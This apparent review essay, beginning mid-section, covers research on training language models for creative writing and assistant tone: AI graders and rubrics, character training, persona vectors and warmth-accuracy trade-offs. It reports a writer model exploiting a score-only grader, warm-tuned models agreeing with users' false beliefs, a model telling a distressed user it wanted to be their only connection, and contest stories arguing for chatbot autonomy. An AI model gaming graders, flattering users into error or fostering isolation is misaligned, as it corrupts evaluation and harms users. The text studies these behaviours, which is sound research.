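| Same model trained with an ordinary reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved the stories, but weaker evidence that the grader's written reasoning was responsible. The ordinary reward model agreed with the screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, so the writing model could learn little from it, and ordinary reward models have done far better on Reddit stories. Gemini also had no special training for the task, which was to continue a story from character profiles and an outline. Win rates don't measure how similar the 300 stories were to one another.

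### Rewards from AI alone

*UniCreative* trained a writing model without example answers. Its reward model had learned from about 43,000 LitBench pairs and 6,000 comparisons of short Chinese greetings. For each prompt, the writing model produced six texts, and the reward model compared each with another of the six, giving 2 points for a win and −2 for a loss. The writing model lost 5 points for outlining a short text or failing to outline a long one, and up to 5 more if the length was wrong.

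The outline rule exists because planning can spoil a short text. When a model had to plan a marketing slogan for Zen Buddhism, it wrote a six-point outline, a slogan beginning "Simplify Your Mind, Elevate Your Now" and then several paragraphs of explanation.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter writing model's score on a general writing benchmark rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and the share of its greetings rated "excellent" rose from 68% to 93.6%. AI graders gave these scores, so it's unclear how much human readers would notice the improvement. The model's word choices also became steadily more predictable during training.

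The model's accuracy at judging which tasks need an outline rose from 74.5% to 91.4%. *UniCreative* calls this ability "emergent", but the reward directly penalised wrong choices, so the improvement is unsurprising.

### The more accurate judge trained a worse writer

Raychev and colleagues used stories to test whether the most accurate grader is also the best one to train with. Their 32-billion-parameter judge of Reddit stories served as the gold model, like the one Gao and colleagues used. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some of these judges answered with only a letter, and others reasoned before answering.

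Each small judge then supplied the preferences for training a writer model with online DPO. The writer produced two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the writer learned from the pair unless the two verdicts cancelled out. The gold judge rated the writer's stories throughout training.

Although the reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories, writers trained with the letter-only judges were better in seven of eight matched settings. In three of the eight, however, the difference was too uncertain to tell which writer was better. At their best, the writers trained with letter-only judges were ahead by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means the gold judge would prefer their stories about two-thirds of the time.

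Writers trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing an average of 130 points by the end, compared with 60 for the others. Even among judges of the same kind, more accurate ones didn't always train better writers. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge did with 82.3%.

Raychev and colleagues hypothesise that this happens because the judges learned from human-written stories, while the writing model's output becomes less like those stories as training continues. Reasoning that leads to the right verdict on familiar stories may fail on unfamiliar ones.

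They also qualify the main result. The two kinds of judge differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold judge answered with only a letter and belonged to the same Qwen family, so it may have shared some preferences with the letter-only judges. When a larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story by the writer trained by letter-only judges in 42, close to an even split. The study had no human readers.

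The preferred stories were also very similar to each other. In one setting, 94% of the stories the letter-only writer produced at its peak had the same opening line.

Judges of humour could have the same problem. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose funnier captions, and a developer could use such a judge to train a caption-writing model. But the judge learned from captions people had submitted, so its accuracy on those is weak evidence of how it would score a model's hundredth variation on one successful formula. If the formula kept scoring well, the caption-writing model would probably use it for every cartoon.

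### Going back to the expert

Developers can keep updating the grader as the writing model changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B writing 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert, scoring each story out of 100 and writing a detailed critique of it.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points, but it took on the order of 100,000 judgements, far more than a person could make. Further training made the stories all much the same, so the researchers chose when to stop by checking how similar the stories had become.

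They then used Qwen3-8B itself as a cheaper grader and measured how much of the 39-point gain each version could recover:

| Grader | Share of the gain recovered | Expert judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with the expert's instructions | 8% | Only to decide when to stop |
| Qwen with rubrics based on the expert's critiques | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Qwen fine-tuned on the expert's critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
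| Qwen fine-tuned on more of the critiques | 100% | 3 times fewer |

Rewriting the rubric helped in the first round but hardly at all afterwards. Fine-tuning the grader on full critiques worked better than fine-tuning it on scores alone, and the writer soon learned to exploit the grader trained only on scores. As in the study by Spangher and colleagues, a trained grader learned preferences that a written rubric left out, but here the preferences were those of another language model.

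### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

If AI judges favour AI prose, training against them will produce more of it. *on slop 1*, a LessWrong post, describes this problem on a small scale. A model picked the best of five generated versions of a paragraph, but its choice was worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human text with a model's rewrites, the post's writer preferred the human version 90% of the time, and the AI judge preferred it 5%.

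Meta's researchers tried to correct the judge by changing its rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, AI judges had usually rated AI versions of paper sections above the experts' originals, and with a standard rubric the AI version won every time. The rubrics were long checklists of the paper's content, so sections scored well if they summarised the whole paper, and experts lost points for leaving things out.

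The team had a language model revise the instructions for writing rubrics, using cases where the AI version had scored higher than the human one. Within seven rounds, the average score on papers kept aside for checking rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for human sections and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for AI sections. The new rubrics favoured economy, careful selection and keeping to the purpose of the section.

The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers and only 0.37 for poorly written ones. This suggests that the rubrics measure some of the quality of the writing, and not only quirks that distinguish people from machines.

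The team then used the rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. It repeated the process for stories, using work by authors such as Pulitzer and Nobel prize winners, and for Wikipedia sections. In the final tests, GPT-5.6 applied the rubrics, with the human original set at 10:

| | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
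| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The comparison with other models gives Meta's an advantage, because Meta trained it on the story rubrics and on two of the three sets of paper rubrics. Training on the first paper set alone had raised its score on that set to 11.0, above the human original, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, so the team added the second set to the training.

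Only 38 human judgements support these results, and the researchers made all of them. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, they preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. They disliked the untrained model's similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". These results are unlikely to be luck, but they show only that the model improved with training. The human tests didn't compare it with the experts' originals or with leading models.

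The rubrics also did not capture an easily measured change in sentence length. Sentences averaged 17 words in the human stories, compared with 13 in the model's stories before training and 27 after. The team added a program that rewarded stories for matching the human text in features such as sentence length and punctuation. This brought the average down to 20 words, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

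A simpler approach is to have a model imitate a good author. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, had AI models and trained writers imitate well-known authors. Expert readers preferred the human imitations when the AI worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI imitations after the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's books. The study tested copying an established style, which is easier than finding a new one.

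### The Unslop fiction contest

The 2026 Unslop contest put AI-written stories before human judges. In the winning story, a foundation gives the narrator a medal for a life spent on "the preservation of feeling", and that night the narrator "lay down in the dark and ate the day". A critic's first impression, reported in The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, was that the results were not slop but not especially good. The critic said the same was true of much human fiction. ChatGPT rated the work very highly.

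The essayist Gwern, who co-wrote an account of the results, thought the best entries were worth reading and might be worth rereading after careful editing. The contest tests models together with the people who prompted them, so it can't show how much any training method contributed.

The stories ranged from urban horror to martial-arts comedy and fairy tales, but Gwern concluded that a large fraction were also allegories about chatbots, typically about their powerlessness and the moral case for giving them more autonomy. Most judges didn't notice this while reading the semi-finalists, according to comments that the user networked quoted in the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*.

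Gwern suggests that small biases, repeated over many words and revisions, pull very different stories towards the same few themes. Readers who look for allegories can easily find them, and human authors also write a lot about writing. But if Gwern is right, counting names, genres or opening lines would miss this similarity.

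## Can an assistant's tone be specified and trained?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long description of how they want their models to behave, including the tone they should use. OpenAI now gives far fewer detailed instructions about tone than it used to.

OpenAI describes the tone it wants in its Model Spec. In early 2025, the document had a section on formatting and another called "Be approachable", which set a default style that OpenAI summarised as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". OpenAI also wanted the model to push back politely when a request went against the user's interests.

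On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired most of the detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The value closest to tone is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as attending to people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on.

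For the user panicking about a presentation in an hour, the 2025 default favours a warm reply. Under the 2026 version, the model must judge from the conversation whether warmth or a blunt list of instructions would help more. This suits tone, which depends so much on the situation, but it is harder to check. Testers can count the bullet points in a reply, but they may disagree about whether it showed care.

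Examples could help show how a value applies to a particular reply, if they cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that in many of the new examples, several independent reasons support the same answer, so the examples don't show what to do when reasons conflict.

Anthropic relies heavily on explanation. Its early constitutions were lists of instructions such as "Choose the response which is more...". According to Lambert, the current one, mostly written by Amanda Askell, explains the reasoning behind its principles. Discussing flattery in Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell said it's fine "to say something that's hard to hear", but that it shouldn't be "harsh and mean". This rules out flattery and harshness but leaves everything in between to judgement. On humour, Anthropic has listed "witty conversationalists"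 among the people whose traits it admires, which doesn't help a model that can't already recognise wit.

Publishing a description of how a model should behave doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Lambert considers it a major unknown how much effort developers put into making models follow these documents. OpenAI has at least begun to measure whether its models do, using tests that Guo and Wolfe introduced in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026).

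### How a description becomes behaviour

Developers call this process character training, and Anthropic first used it on Claude 3. Askell described the steps in an interview that Lambert quotes. She writes a trait, as a phrase or a longer description. The model generates user messages relevant to the trait, generates answers to them, and ranks those answers by how well they fit the trait. The rankings become training data, much as in Constitutional AI.

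Askell says this uses no human data, so people's taste affects the result through how they word each trait and through Anthropic's researchers closely checking how it changes the model.

Anthropic hasn't released the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published an open version and used it to give three small models 11 different personas, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and sycophantic ones:

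1. *Write the character.* A person writes about ten statements in the first person. One for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. *Make comparisons.* A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without seeing the statements. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
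3. *Let the model elaborate.* The small model writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as a biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts fills in details that the original statements left out.

Unlike Anthropic's method, this one has no judge, so the in-character answer always counts as better, even if its joke is feeble or badly timed. Training can therefore teach when to joke only if the larger model's answers already leave out jokes where they don't fit.

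The models did adopt the personas. When asked where to buy steroids, every version of Llama 3.1 8B in the published examples declined to help, but the sarcastic one suggested that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. When Maiya and colleagues told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, a classifier could still usually recognise the persona. On average, it did so more reliably than for models whose persona had been set by a prompt.

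These tests measure whether a character is recognisable and consistent, not whether people enjoy talking to it. GLM 4.5 Air also judged several of the results, although it had supplied the answers the models learned from.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability, except with a deliberately malicious persona. However, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the Qwen model's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and to 47.9% with one meant to tell hard truths. Llama's score hardly changed with the loving persona, and Gemma's rose slightly.

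### Reading a trait inside the model

Developers can also look for a trait in the numbers that make up a model's hidden state. Lambert explains the method, which Chen and others introduced in 2025. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one that brings out a trait such as flattery and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the software averages its hidden states for each set of answers. The difference is the persona vector:

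v = average with the trait − average without it

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and that flattering answers averaged (0.9, 0.2) and the others (0.3, 0.4). The vector is the difference between these averages, (0.6, −0.2). The software scores a new answer by calculating how far its hidden state lies in that direction. The flattering average scores 0.79 and the other average 0.16. An answer at (0.4, 0.3) scores 0.28, so it is much nearer the unflattering end.

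The same vector can change the model's behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of it to the hidden state, h, at every token:

h ← h + α × v

With α = 0.5, the hidden state moves from (0.4, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.2), which gives a flattery reading of 0.60. A negative α makes the model less flattering. Changing α requires no retraining, so a company could serve one model with many personalities.

In practice, steering is less predictable. *PERSONA* (2026) found that traits generally got stronger as α increased, but that traits in conflict with safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to shift even with strong steering. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found the vectors useful for detecting personality but unreliable for controlling it, because an explicit description of a personality in the prompt consistently overrode them. Steering can also grossly exaggerate a trait.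 When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama towards sarcasm, it answered a question about vaccines with capital letters and a very long chain of hyphenated adverbs.

The method can also fail to detect traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which traced vectors for humour, impoliteness and sycophancy, warns that the method can miss weaker forms of a trait early in training because it needs coherent answers that clearly display the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure can't extract some traits at all, although a vector taken from a related model sometimes reveals them.

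A more basic limit is that a humour vector comes from answers in which the model attempted humour, so a high reading probably indicates only another attempt. The paper-jam joke and the deadline joke could get the same reading. Likewise, a sycophancy reading may be much the same whether the model agrees with a user who is right or with one who is wrong.

The readings seem more useful for noticing when a model's manner changes. Lambert describes work by Lu and others, who extracted vectors for over 275 roles, from engineer to trickster, and found that the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that assistant, and by the sixteenth turn it told the user it wanted to be their only connection. When the researchers kept the reading for this resemblance from falling below a set threshold,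 the model stayed friendly but warned the user against isolation.

### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations.

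The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%. What the user added to the question also mattered:

| User's message | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
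| With admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees that it is flat. The figure in the paper's abstract is 10 to 30 extra points, which is well above the average effect.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. After this training, the models' error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before, and they made fewer errors than the warm models throughout. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the difference. This is good evidence that the warm rewriting caused the extra errors, though the two styles may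 differ in more than warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, disagree. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and included a version with ChatGPT's original answers, which nobody had made warmer or colder. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by almost the same amount either way:

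| | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual test questions. That may well be true of small models, but it doesn't easily explain why larger models kept their accuracy when trained on cold versions of such conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues had noticed that only their smallest model lost general knowledge, so both teams could be right about the models they tested.

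A second experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the worry about warmth. They built a smaller training set closer to the test questions, in two versions. One was warm throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm with users who were wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. This time, accuracy on trivia and common falsehoods barely changed with either version. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the average honesty score fell from 50% to 35% with uniform warmth and was 52% with the varied tone. The firm answers may also have differed in content, so tone may not be the only cause of the gap.

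Training can evidently separate warmth from deference to some degree. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a method that made every model tested warmer and safer, with a modest drop in general knowledge.

### One tone for everyone?

In April 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered them. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o that August, users complained that the new model was cold. Such complaints show how strongly some people feel, but not what most users prefer. They also show that people can get attached to a particular manner over months of use, which raters comparing two answers to one prompt would miss.

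OpenAI responded by offering more choice. It introduced Professional, Candid and Quirky tones in November 2025, according to *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025). In December it added controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, headers and lists, each with the options "More", "Less" and "Default".

OpenAI still adjusts the default. On the day it retired most of the Spec's style guidance, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans didn't change.

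The case for settings is that people's tastes differ and some preferences, such as fewer emoji, are easy to state. A setting is also simpler than training a reward model for each person, and users can see and reverse it. But it records what someone usually wants, and a person whose presentation is going badly is unlikely to open a menu and change it before asking for help.

A warmth setting could also change more than the tone. When Ibrahim and colleagues instructed models to be warm instead of retraining them, the side effects were smaller and less consistent, but performance still fell by up to 14 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth everywhere cut GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. With Llama 8B, the same prompt raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65% and halved the score for medical reasoning. Neither team tested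 ChatGPT's controls, but the results are a good reason to check accuracy and sycophancy at every setting a company offers, including with upset users.

An assistant's default tone should probably vary with the subject. Shi and colleagues also tried a prompt asking GPT-4o mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones. It produced the best trivia score of the eight prompts they tested but lowered the model's mathematics score by about one point. Even with the most successful prompt, GPT-4o mini still gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a test designed to elicit it.
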